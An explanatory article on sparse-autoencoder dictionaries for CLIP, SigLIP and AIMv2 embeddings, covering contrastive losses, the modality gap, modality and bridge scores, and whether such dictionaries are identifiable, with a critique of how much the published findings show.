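# Sparse features in vision-language embeddings: what they show about multimodal meaning and how far to trust them

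## What are vision-language embeddings, and how are they broken into sparse parts?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. Two well-known examples, OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Google's SigLIP (2023), are dual encoders, which have one network for images and another for text. Each network converts its input into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Both lists have the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become points in the same space, and software can measure how close they are. This makes it possible to search a photo library with a sentence, or to sort pictures into categories the model wasn't trained on.

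An embedding is hard to read because its individual numbers rarely stand for anything a person could name. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They hope that each direction has a meaning, such as "surfboard" or "black and white", and that the full set describes how the model joins vision and language. But the set might only be a convenient way of writing down the model's outputs. Deciding between these possibilities requires some knowledge of how the model produces embeddings.

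### How two encoders come to share a space

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions collected from the internet. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. The encoders turn image $i$ into a vector $x_i$ and caption $j$ into a vector $y_j$, both scaled to length one, so that the dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. A batch allows $N \times N$ pairings, of which only $N$ are real. Contrastive training pulls the matched vectors together and pushes the mismatched ones apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

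$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among the $N$ candidates. The other half of the loss uses the probability of the right image given a caption, and CLIP averages the two halves.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the odds. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and a wrong one has 0.25. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of the right caption are 1.05 to 1. At 0.01, where CLIP's temperature ends up after training, they are about 148 to 1. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the fraction unchanged, so the loss depends only on the differences between cosines. A matched pair can therefore be quite far apart as long as the mismatched pairs are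 farther apart.

SigLIP has the same two-encoder design with a different loss. In place of a contest among $N$ captions, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every one of the $N^2$ pairings as its own yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_{ij}\,(t\, x_i \cdot y_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

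Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, $t$ replaces $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias. Almost all pairings are mismatches, so Zhai and colleagues start training with $t = 10$ and $b = -10$. At those values, a pair with a cosine of zero gets a match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true share of matches in a large batch. Each term can be calculated without the rest of the batch, so the loss takes less computation than CLIP's, and it did better than CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000. The new loss changes the geometry of the joint space less than it seems to, because the bias can absorb a uniform shift in the cosines. As in CLIP, matched pairs need not be close in absolute terms.

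Apple's AIMv2 is trained differently. In *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders*, Fini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) trained an image encoder together with a decoder that predicts an image's patches one by one, then the words of its caption. The loss adds the squared error on the patches to the usual prediction loss on the words. It doesn't compare image embeddings with text embeddings, and there is no separate text encoder at this stage. One is added later using the method introduced in *LiT* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021), which freezes a finished image encoder and trains only a text encoder, contrastively, to match it. After this tuning on 3 billion pairs, AIMv2 reached 77.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, without training on its categories. CLIP scored 75.5% and SigLIP 80.4%. Apple's public model *aimv2-large-patch14-224-lit* is of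 this kind. It takes an image and several sentences and returns a score for each sentence.

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to decompose the embeddings of four models: these three and SigLIP 2, SigLIP's successor. The paper does not name the AIMv2 checkpoint it used. If that checkpoint was LiT-tuned, it differs from the other three models because its image encoder was already fixed when the text encoder was trained to match it, whereas CLIP trained both encoders together.

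### The modality gap

One might expect a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" to land in nearly the same place. They do not. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs, and subtracted the average caption embedding from the average image embedding:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

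In CLIP, where every embedding has length 1, the vector between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding has length 0.82. The images occupy one region and the captions another, with no overlap. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap (a modality is a kind of input) and also found it in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Papadimitriou and colleagues report the same separation in all four of their models, where two images or two texts are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text.

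Liang and colleagues traced the start of the gap to the encoders' random initial weights. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so two encoders start out apart even when both process the same data. Training then fails to close the gap. When Liang and colleagues manually moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together, the loss went up, though this increase disappeared at higher temperatures.

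Later work points more to the contrastive loss as a cause of the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* argued that random initial weights create the gap and the loss preserves it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case that removed all the previously proposed causes together, still found a gap, and suggested the name "contrastive gap". In what may be the cleanest test, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two small image encoders identical starting weights and fed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was only one modality and no initial gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once.

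They attribute the gap to the fraction in the loss, whose numerator pulls an image towards its own caption and whose denominator pushes it away from all the others. Because the two encoders share no weights, they can satisfy that push by moving the image embeddings as a group away from the caption embeddings. If this is right, adding comparisons within a modality (image against image, caption against caption) should remove that pressure, and when Mager and colleagues did so, the gap shrank even at low temperature. The digit experiment establishes that the loss can create a gap by itself, but it is harder to say how much of CLIP's gap arose this way, because CLIP's image and text embeddings also started in different cones.

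Researchers still disagree about the role of training data in the modality gap. A caption mentions only a little of what its image contains, and both *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) and *UOT-Gap* (2026) credit Schrodi and colleagues with linking this imbalance of information to the gap. However, *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) analyzes a case where two images share one caption and finds that the loss is lowest when all three points coincide. This case doesn't settle much because it has only three points and doesn't use a low temperature, the condition under which Mager and colleagues saw a gap open.

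Whatever its cause, the gap means that an SAE trained on images and text together receives two separate clouds of points. Most of the features researchers have found this way are active for only one modality.

### Meanings as directions

Breaking an embedding into directions makes sense only if the model stores meaning that way. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it, a vector $h(x)$ inside a network satisfies the hypothesis, for a given set of properties of the input $x$, if there are fixed directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ with

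$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ measures how far property $j$ is present. A photograph of a red bus would be some amount of a "red" direction plus some amount of a "bus" direction, plus whatever else the picture contains.

An embedding has only a few hundred dimensions, and there are far more nameable things than that, so if each has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap. Reading off one property then picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues show with a small example why this can still work. A single number represents two properties, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A decoder that takes positive values as the first property and negative values as the second is right whenever at most one is present. It fails only when both occur together and cancel to zero, which hardly ever happens if both are rare. Sparsity, meaning that few properties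 are present at once, makes the overlap tolerable, and sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that it holds.

The hypothesis has some support, because images can be classified well from category names alone, which suggests that meaningful directions exist. But an SAE returns directions for any set of points, so the fact that it returns them is not evidence for the hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

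Sparse autoencoders descend from decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out. The version that Papadimitriou and colleagues use has very few parts. Write an embedding as a row vector $a$ with $d$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ and adds a learned bias $b$, which gives one score for each of $c$ features. A sparsity step $\Pi$ sets most of the scores to zero, and what remains is the code $z$. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary $D$, a matrix whose $c$ rows are the learned directions, each of length at most one:

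$$z = \Pi(aW + b), \qquad \hat{a} = zD$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make the squared error $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ small over the whole dataset of 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. The objective has no term for meaning or for whether an input is an image or a text. Papadimitriou and colleagues set $c$ to 4,096 in the runs they used to compare dictionaries.

The variants differ mainly in the sparsity step. The simplest, ReLU, sets negative scores to zero. JumpReLU also removes positive scores below a learned threshold. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest positive scores for each input, which fixes the number of active features in advance. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of $B$ inputs, keeping the $B \times k$ largest scores overall, so a complicated input can use more than $k$ features and a simple one fewer. Papadimitriou and colleagues chose BatchTopK because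 it gave slightly more accurate reconstructions than the others at the same sparsity.

A small example that can be worked by hand uses a three-dimensional space, a dictionary of four directions and two embeddings of length one, $a = (0.48,\ 0.80,\ 0.36)$ and $a' = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$. For simplicity, the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the embedding, with no bias. A trained encoder has its own weights and may score directions differently.

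| Direction | Score for $a$ | Score for $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.48 | 0 |
| $d_2 = (0,\ 1,\ 0)$ | 0.80 | 0 |
| $d_3 = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 0.36 | 1 |
| $d_4 = (0.6,\ 0,\ -0.8)$ | 0 | −0.8 |

Under TopK with $k = 2$, the code for $a$ keeps 0.80 and 0.48. The reconstruction is $0.48\,d_1 + 0.80\,d_2 = (0.48,\ 0.80,\ 0)$, which misses the third coordinate and leaves a squared error of $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$. The second embedding, $a'$, has only one positive score, and $1 \cdot d_3$ rebuilds it exactly, so it uses only one of its two allowed features. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores across both embeddings, which are 1, 0.80, 0.48 and 0.36. This gives $a$ three features and $a'$ one, and both reconstructions are exact.

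Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does. One is the count of active features per input, written $\ell_0$. The other is explained variance, or $R^2$, which Papadimitriou and colleagues, in a shorter account of the same work, define as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|A - ZD\|^2}{\|A - \bar{A}\|^2}$$

where the rows of $A$ are the embeddings, the rows of $Z$ are their codes, and $\bar{A}$ repeats the average embedding in every row. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Answering with the average every time scores 0. In the worked case, TopK's squared error of 0.13 compares with a total variance of 0.64, so $R^2$ is about 0.80.

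$R^2$ should be read alongside the number of active features, since almost any dictionary can reach a high $R^2$ with enough of them. In a joint space, part of the variance is also easy to explain. *Mind the Gap* reports an average cosine between embeddings of 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. Given these figures and the gap of 0.82, a dictionary of two directions, one pointing at the centre of the images and one at the centre of the captions, would explain roughly a quarter of the variance in an equal mix of the two, even though it could only distinguish images from captions.

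### Three claims that need different evidence

Even if an SAE rebuilds each CLIP embedding well from a handful of features, and many of the features look meaningful, that may not justify strong conclusions about them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from detecting a property in a network's activations to fully explaining the computation. For embeddings, three claims matter most.

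The most modest claim is that the dictionary describes the embeddings. The evidence for it is a high $R^2$ at a stated $\ell_0$ on embeddings not used to train the SAE, and a better score than simpler methods get at the same sparsity. This does not establish that the embeddings are really built from the dictionary's directions. Shi and colleagues treat establishing that as a further step, identification, because a different dictionary may rebuild the same vectors just as well.

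Only an intervention can support the second claim, that the features affect what the model outputs. One can replace every embedding with its reconstruction and check whether search and classification still work, or ablate a single feature (remove its contribution) and measure what changes. A dual encoder's output is a dot product, so removing feature $i$ from an image embedding changes its dot product with a caption $y$ by exactly $z_i\, d_i \cdot y$, before any rescaling to length one. Removing almost any direction, even a random one, will therefore have some effect, so a change alone is weak evidence. A convincing result has to be specific. Removing "surfboard" should damage the match with captions about surfboards, leave other captions mostly unaffected, and do so more than removing an arbitrary direction of the same size would.

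The most ambitious claim is that the features show how the model arrives at its embeddings. An embedding is the final output of many layers of computation, and a sparse autoencoder trained on embeddings gets no data from the earlier layers. Two encoders that work quite differently inside could in principle produce identical embeddings, and the same training run would then produce the same dictionary for both. To support the claim, researchers would need to change activations or weights in the earlier layers and show that the feature-based explanation predicts the effects, including in cases not used to develop it.

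Researchers can easily drift from the first claim to the third. Barez and colleagues look back at a wave of studies from 2016 to 2019 that catalogued the information present in network activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. Papadimitriou and colleagues present their results as "new insight into how multimodal meaning is constructed", which is the language of the third claim, but they measured only finished embeddings.

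## What did sparse autoencoders find in these embeddings?

Papadimitriou and colleagues (Conference on Language Modeling, 2025) asked how a model can relate a picture to its description when it keeps images and captions in separate regions. They found that almost all the activity in their dictionaries belongs to features that respond only to images or only to text. They also found pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that seem to link the two. These links are harder to interpret than the separation between image and text features, because any accurate dictionary has to contain some links.

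### Choosing a dictionary

The study compared five ways of fitting a dictionary to its COCO embeddings: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, and Semi-NMF (semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation). Semi-NMF has no encoder. It searches directly for a dictionary and a set of codes whose product approximates the embeddings, and requires only that the strengths in the codes are not negative.

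At the same number of active features, all four autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than Semi-NMF. Papadimitriou and colleagues preferred BatchTopK because it had a slight lead in accuracy and needed less tuning than most of the others.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, got a similar ranking on CLIP with a million embeddings of images and captions from the web. (Thomas Fel worked on both papers.) With about 20 active features per input, $R^2$ was 0.69 for ReLU, 0.74 for JumpReLU and 0.78 for TopK and BatchTopK. Matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that best fits what remains of the embedding and subtracts it, reached 0.86. BatchTopK is therefore a reasonable choice but not the most accurate one, and at this setting its reconstructions miss more than a fifth of the variance.

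### Most of the activity belongs to one modality

A feature's energy, in Papadimitriou and colleagues' definition, is its average strength over the dataset. It is very unevenly distributed. In SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features account for about 99% of the total, and these are also the features that tend to return when the autoencoder is retrained. To see which modality uses a feature, the study computes a modality score:

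$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in an input's code. One average is over all images and the other over all captions, including those where the feature is inactive. Averaging each modality separately keeps the score from depending on whether the dataset has more captions than images. A feature with an average strength of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. A feature that fires three times as often on images as on captions, with the same strength, gets the same score as one that fires equally often on both but three times as strongly on images.

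In all four models, the histogram of modality scores peaks at 0 and 1. Some features cluster around 0.5, which means they fire for both images and captions. This cluster almost disappears when the histogram weights each feature by its energy, because nearly all the energy goes to features that fire for only images or only captions.

Some of this is expected given the modality gap, because an autoencoder can remove a lot of error by reconstructing the centres of the image and caption clouds. The decoder in this study has no constant term, so features have to supply the centres. A direction that points at the centre of the captions will have very high energy and a modality score near 0 without representing anything specific to any caption.

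Features like this occur in the matching-pursuit autoencoders that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained. The most energetic text-only features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one another. They never fired together, but between them they were active on nearly half of all inputs, meaning almost every caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues interpret them as small variations on a constant. If BatchTopK dictionaries contain similar features, the energy-weighted histogram partly measures the modality gap again.

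### Directions that are neutral but fire for one modality

A feature that fires only for captions might still point in a direction that has little to do with the difference between captions and images. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting the embeddings onto each feature's direction and measuring how accurately the resulting scores separated images from text. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. In the same kind of test, Dhimoïla and colleagues use equal numbers of images and captions, subtract the average score, and assign everything above zero to one modality.

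Many directions were poor classifiers, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The features with the most energy generally scored close to 1, but features less aligned with modality still had a fair amount of energy.

The paper reports this result in two nearly opposite ways. Its abstract places many features "close to – but not entirely within – the subspace defining modality". Its introduction describes a large proportion of them as "almost orthogonal" to that subspace, as does the summary that Papadimitriou and colleagues published in April 2025. The data fit "almost orthogonal", because a direction close to the modality subspace would classify well and these features classify badly. Elsewhere the paper calls the same features close to a "modality-agnostic subspace", so the abstract's wording may be a slip for that phrase.

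The accuracies are easy to overinterpret, because a direction that leans only slightly towards one modality can still classify inputs well. In CLIP, the centres of the image and caption clouds are 0.82 apart. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the line between them is almost orthogonal to it, at 84 degrees, and puts the average image and caption scores 0.082 apart. Within one modality, the average cosines reported in *Mind the Gap* imply a standard deviation of about 0.032 along a typical direction, if CLIP's 512 dimensions share the variance equally. Assuming bell-shaped scores and a cut-off halfway between the averages, a rough calculation gives an accuracy of 90% for this direction and above 99% for one with a cosine of 0.2. Learned directions may pick up more variation than a typical one, which would lower these accuracies.

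By the same calculation, a randomly chosen direction has an accuracy of about 65%, since most directions in 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to any given line. An accuracy near 50% shows that a direction does not encode modality, but a direction with no meaning at all would often score nearly as low. This weakens Papadimitriou and colleagues' inference that a feature with near-chance accuracy probably encodes some meaning independent of modality. They also report in an appendix that these features tend to be low-energy, and low-energy features are the least likely to return on retraining.

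A direction that barely separates images from captions can still fire only for captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity step, which leaves a feature active only where its score is unusually high. In the example they plot, one direction's image and caption scores overlap heavily, but only captions reach the cut-off. They call this the SAE projection effect.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose image and caption scores follow bell curves, with caption scores half a standard deviation higher on average. A classifier that uses this direction is right only 60% of the time. But if the cut-off is three standard deviations above the image average, 0.13% of images and 0.62% of captions pass it. Captions pass almost five times as often, which gives a modality score of about 0.18 if the feature is equally strong on both when it fires. If the difference in averages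 is one standard deviation, the classifier is right 69% of the time and the modality score falls to about 0.06.

The effect can therefore be large, but with bell-shaped scores it doesn't turn a direction at 55% or 60% accuracy into a feature that never fires for images. The rest of the split might come from scores that are not bell-shaped, or from the encoder. A sparse autoencoder selects features with one matrix, $W$, and rebuilds the embedding with another, $D$, so the column of $W$ that decides when a feature fires can lean heavily towards captions even if the feature's direction in $D$ is neutral. Running the classifier test on the columns of $W$ as well as the rows of $D$ would show how much of the split comes from the encoder.

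On either explanation, the modality score depends partly on the autoencoder. Papadimitriou and colleagues accept this for the near-neutral features, whose one-sided use they attribute to thresholding "rather than geometry". That is hard to reconcile with their broader statement that the space is "organized primarily in terms of modality". The broader statement is justified in that a gap separates the image embeddings from the text embeddings. It doesn't follow that the model has one direction for bananas in pictures and another for bananas in captions, and Dhimoïla and colleagues have since trained dictionaries on several of the same models in which most features are used for both images and text.

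### Bridges between image features and text features

If the busiest features each belong to one modality, there ought to be some relation between the features active on a photograph and those active on its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure it with the bridge score. For feature $i$ in the image's code and feature $j$ in the caption's code, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z^{I}_i\, z^{T}_j\big]\;(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

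where $z^I$ is the code of an image, $z^T$ is the code of its caption, and the average runs over matched pairs. The first factor is large when the two features are often strongly active on the same pair. The second is the dot product of their directions, which equals their cosine when both have length one. With 4,096 features there are almost 17 million such scores.

VLM-Explore, an online tool for browsing the results, shows each feature with the inputs that activate it most and draws lines to the features with which it has the highest bridge scores. An image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of caption features with related descriptions. A caption feature for bananas in CLIP connects to image features for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas. Other examples concern activities, such as holding an umbrella, and visual qualities, such as black-and-white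 photography.

The researchers named the features by interpreting a few top examples, and some of the names are debatable. The paper presents "wooden" as a texture feature, but all three captions printed with it describe something on a wooden table. One of the three captions under "cat sitting" is about a dog. The links still look sensible, since caption features for bananas are unlikely to be linked to pictures of bananas by chance.

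Papadimitriou and colleagues present the bridges as explaining how the model matches images with text even though the features that dominate reconstruction are specific to one modality. Whether these two facts are in tension depends on what the bridge scores sum to.

### The total is fixed in advance

Summing the bridge score over every pair of features gives

$$\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i z^{I}_i d_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j z^{T}_j d_j\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat a^{I} \cdot \hat a^{T}\big]$$

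The first bracket sums the image's active directions, each multiplied by its strength, which gives the reconstructed image embedding $\hat a^I$. The second bracket gives the reconstructed caption embedding $\hat a^T$ in the same way. The bridge scores therefore always add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed image and caption embeddings of matched pairs.

Dividing a dot product among pairs of features is not unusual. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) notes that a dual encoder's output depends on interactions between its two inputs, and it divides CLIP's similarity score among pairs of caption phrases and image regions. But the derivation above works for any dictionary, regardless of how the directions were chosen or whether they mean anything.

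For example, CLIP's 512 coordinate axes and their negatives, which are included so that no strength has to be below zero, form a dictionary that rebuilds every embedding exactly. Nobody would call its directions concepts, yet its bridge scores add up to the average cosine between images and their captions. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of road-construction hazards and measured that average as 0.243. On those pictures, the bridge scores of every dictionary with exact reconstructions would add up to 0.243.

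The total can change when the reconstruction is less exact. A total of 0.243 is guaranteed to stay positive only if the squared error per embedding is as low as 0.013, and Dhimoïla and colleagues measured an error of 0.22 for BatchTopK on CLIP. But errors in unrelated directions add little to an average dot product, so a much rougher reconstruction should normally keep most of the total.

Where the bridges lie depends on the dictionary. If the dictionary is the coordinate axes, the positive scores connect each feature to itself, because images and captions use the same axes. If the dictionary splits completely by modality, no feature is active in both codes, so every self-connection is zero and the whole total must come from pairs of an image feature and a text feature. Bridges between the modalities must therefore exist, provided the reconstruction preserves the similarity of matched pairs.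 The tension that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe would have arisen only if the bridges had been missing.

Real dictionaries fall in between. Dhimoïla and colleagues added up the bridge scores in BatchTopK dictionaries for CLIP, separating scores that involve at least one feature used by both modalities from scores between single-modality features only. The two sums were about equal in a dictionary with eight times as many features as dimensions and a target of 20 active features per input. With 64 times as many features as dimensions and a target of 50 active, the sum involving shared features was 2.7 times as large as the other. They counted a feature as shared if images supplied between 5% and 95% of its energy (average squared strength), which is a generous criterion. Even so, the share of the total between single-modality features was about half in the first dictionary and about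 a quarter in the second, though both were for the same CLIP model.

### Subtracting the score of unrelated pairs

If the total is fixed, anything of interest must be in the individual scores, but a raw bridge score can be high just because both features fire strongly on every input. Suppose an image feature fires with strength 0.9 on every image, a caption feature fires with strength 0.8 on every caption, and the cosine between their directions is 0.4. The pair contributes $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.288$ every time, so its average is also 0.288. That is likely to be one of the highest scores in a dictionary, yet the pair carries no information about which caption belongs to which image.

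Shuffling the captions exposes this. When each image has a randomly chosen caption, the strengths of the two features are independent, and the average of their product becomes the product of their averages. Subtracting that baseline gives a corrected score:

$$C_{ij} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[z^{I}_i z^{T}_j\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z^{I}_i\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[z^{T}_j\big]\Big)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The bracketed term is the covariance of the two strengths over matched pairs. The table compares the constant feature pair with two other feature pairs that have the same strengths when active and the same cosine of 0.4. The surfboard features fire on 1% of matched pairs, always together.

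| Image feature | Caption feature | Raw score | Score with shuffled captions | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | Every caption | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Surfboards | Surfboards | 0.00288 | 0.00003 | 0.00285 |
| Surfboards | Every caption | 0.00288 | 0.00288 | 0 |

The constant pair's raw score is 100 times the surfboard pair's. The last row matters more to anyone using VLM-Explore. When a user selects the surfboard image feature, the caption feature for surfboards has the same raw score as one that fires on every caption. After the correction, only the surfboard pair keeps a positive score. The near-constant features that Dhimoïla and colleagues found suggest that such ties could occur in practice.

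Neither group's formula includes the correction. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the co-activation term as a cross-covariance, but their printed formula is the plain average product, as in the original paper.

The baseline accounts for most of CLIP's total. In the study of construction hazards, the average cosine was 0.178 for 22,200 mismatched pairs of pictures and descriptions and 0.243 for matched pairs. With exact reconstructions, about 73% of the summed bridge score would remain after shuffling the pairs, and only 0.065 would be specific to matched pairs. This set of pictures is small and unusual, so the proportion may differ on COCO, but the baseline is positive whenever the mean image embedding and mean caption embedding have a positive dot product. Adding the same baseline to every pair doesn't change CLIP's training loss.

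The corrected scores also have a fixed total, which is the average dot product of matched reconstructions minus that of shuffled ones. Contrastive training is meant to make matched pairs more similar than mismatched ones, so a positive total confirms that CLIP learned its task and that the reconstructions preserve the result. Evidence about the features has to come from how the total is distributed: whether a few pairs account for most of it, whether those pairs match in meaning, and whether they do so more often than pairs from an arbitrary dictionary of equal accuracy. The paper's examples bear on whether pairs match in meaning, but they are selected, and the paper does not compare them with pairs from such a dictionary.

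### What the authors conclude about multimodal meaning

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the joint space is organised first by modality, and that single-modality features are related through similarities in the part of the space orthogonal to modality. They say the bridge matrix helps explain "why the model succeeds at cross-modal alignment". In their April 2025 summary, they go a little further and recommend sparse autoencoders as reliable tools for studying and improving vision-language models.

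There is good evidence that the dictionaries describe the embeddings. BatchTopK describes the embeddings of four different models compactly and fairly accurately, and many of its most active features have recognisable content. The modality split describes well how these dictionaries behave, but it is less clear that it describes the models themselves.

The bridge scores are close to, but not quite, evidence that the features affect what the model outputs. They measure exactly how much each pair of features contributes to the dot product of the reconstructed embeddings, but this is true by definition and would also be true for the coordinate axes. The study did not remove any features to test whether search or classification changed in the way expected from their labels.

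To explain "why the model succeeds", the features would have to show how the model arrives at its embeddings. That is the most ambitious claim, and the study has no data on the layers where this happens. The dot product between an image and its caption exists before anyone trains an autoencoder. A dictionary divides that dot product among pairs of features. Another equally accurate dictionary would divide it among different pairs, and the bridge scores give no reason to prefer one division to the other.

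## Why can different dictionaries describe the same embeddings?

More than one dictionary may be able to rebuild the same embeddings accurately. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the limits on sparsity and dictionary size rule out all others. Papadimitriou and colleagues found dictionaries that split by modality. If an equally good dictionary without the split exists, the split is weak evidence about CLIP.

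### One concept, two descriptions

In a two-dimensional space, let the horizontal axis measure how much an embedding means "banana" and let the vertical axis measure modality. A photograph of a banana is at (1, 0.5) and its caption is at (1, −0.5). (Real embeddings have length one, but leaving these unscaled keeps the arithmetic simple.)

A "split" dictionary has one direction for bananas in photographs, pointing at (1, 0.5), and another for bananas in captions, pointing at (1, −0.5). It represents each embedding with one active feature, at a strength of √1.25, or about 1.12. A "shared" dictionary has a banana direction (1, 0), an image offset (0, 1) and a caption offset (0, −1). It represents the photograph as one unit of the banana direction plus half a unit of the image offset. Both dictionaries reconstruct both embeddings exactly.

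Suppose there are $n$ concepts, each with its own axis at right angles to the rest. The split dictionary needs two directions per concept, or $2n$ in total, while the shared one needs only $n + 2$, one per concept plus the two offsets.

| | Split | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for $n$ concepts | $2n$ | $n+2$ |
| Active features per embedding | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error with one feature allowed | 0 | 0.25 |
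| Squared error with two allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| Modality score of "banana" | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

The bridge scores also differ. In the split dictionary, a single bridge of 0.75 joins the two banana features. In the shared one, the banana feature has a bridge of 1 to itself, and the two offsets have a bridge of −0.25 to each other. The total is 0.75 in both dictionaries, which is the dot product of the photograph and caption embeddings.

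Which dictionary an autoencoder learns depends on its settings. If it can use only one feature per embedding and has $2n$ directions, the split dictionary has the lower error. If it can use two features per embedding but has fewer than $2n$ directions, only the shared dictionary fits, provided there are more than two concepts. If it can use two features and has at least $2n$ directions, both dictionaries are exact, so squared error doesn't distinguish them. A ReLU autoencoder trained with a penalty on the sum of strengths would then favour the split dictionary, because its strengths sum to 1.12, compared with 1.5 for the shared one.

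Intermediate settings give a mixture of split and shared concepts. With 100 concepts, 150 directions and one active feature, the lowest error comes from giving 50 concepts a separate direction for each modality and the other 50 a single shared direction. Half the concepts would look split and half shared, even though all 100 are represented in the same way in the embeddings.

Most photographs contain more than one concept, which makes the two dictionaries more evenly matched. Suppose every photograph and caption has ten concepts and the same offset as before. The split dictionary needs ten active features and the shared one eleven. Each split direction now includes only a tenth of the offset, so it tilts about 3 degrees away from pure meaning, and the photograph and caption versions of "banana" have a cosine of 0.995. But if only the ten highest-scoring features can be active, each version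 still fires for one modality only, because the photograph version scores slightly higher on every photograph and the caption version on every caption. This may be one source of the features Papadimitriou and colleagues found that have a nearly modality-neutral direction but fire mostly for one modality.

### When only one dictionary is possible

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine their dictionary. Suppose the data are combinations of $m$ directions, with at most $k$ active at a time. Suppose also that no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same vector (the spark condition), and that the data include enough samples of the different combinations. Then any dictionary of $m$ directions that rebuilds the data exactly, with at most $k$ active at a time, has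 the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

With one active feature, every sample lies along one of the true directions, so another dictionary needs a direction along each of them, which uses up all $m$ of its places. With two active features, samples that combine "red" and "bus" fill a plane, and many pairs of directions span the same plane. "Red" can be recovered because it also occurs with "apple", and the red–bus plane meets the red–apple plane only along the red direction. The theorem in Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, requires that the combinations that include a direction have nothing else in common. If red things were always buses, the data would determine the plane but not the two directions in it.

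The banana example is ambiguous partly because its strengths never vary. A photograph at (2, 0.5), with more banana and the same offset, would help distinguish the dictionaries. With one active feature, the split dictionary would reconstruct this point with a squared error of 0.20, while the shared dictionary would reconstruct it exactly using two. But if the split dictionary may also use two, it can reconstruct the point exactly by adding 1.5 times the photograph vector to 0.5 times the caption vector. The shared dictionary's only advantage is then that it needs fewer directions when there are many concepts.

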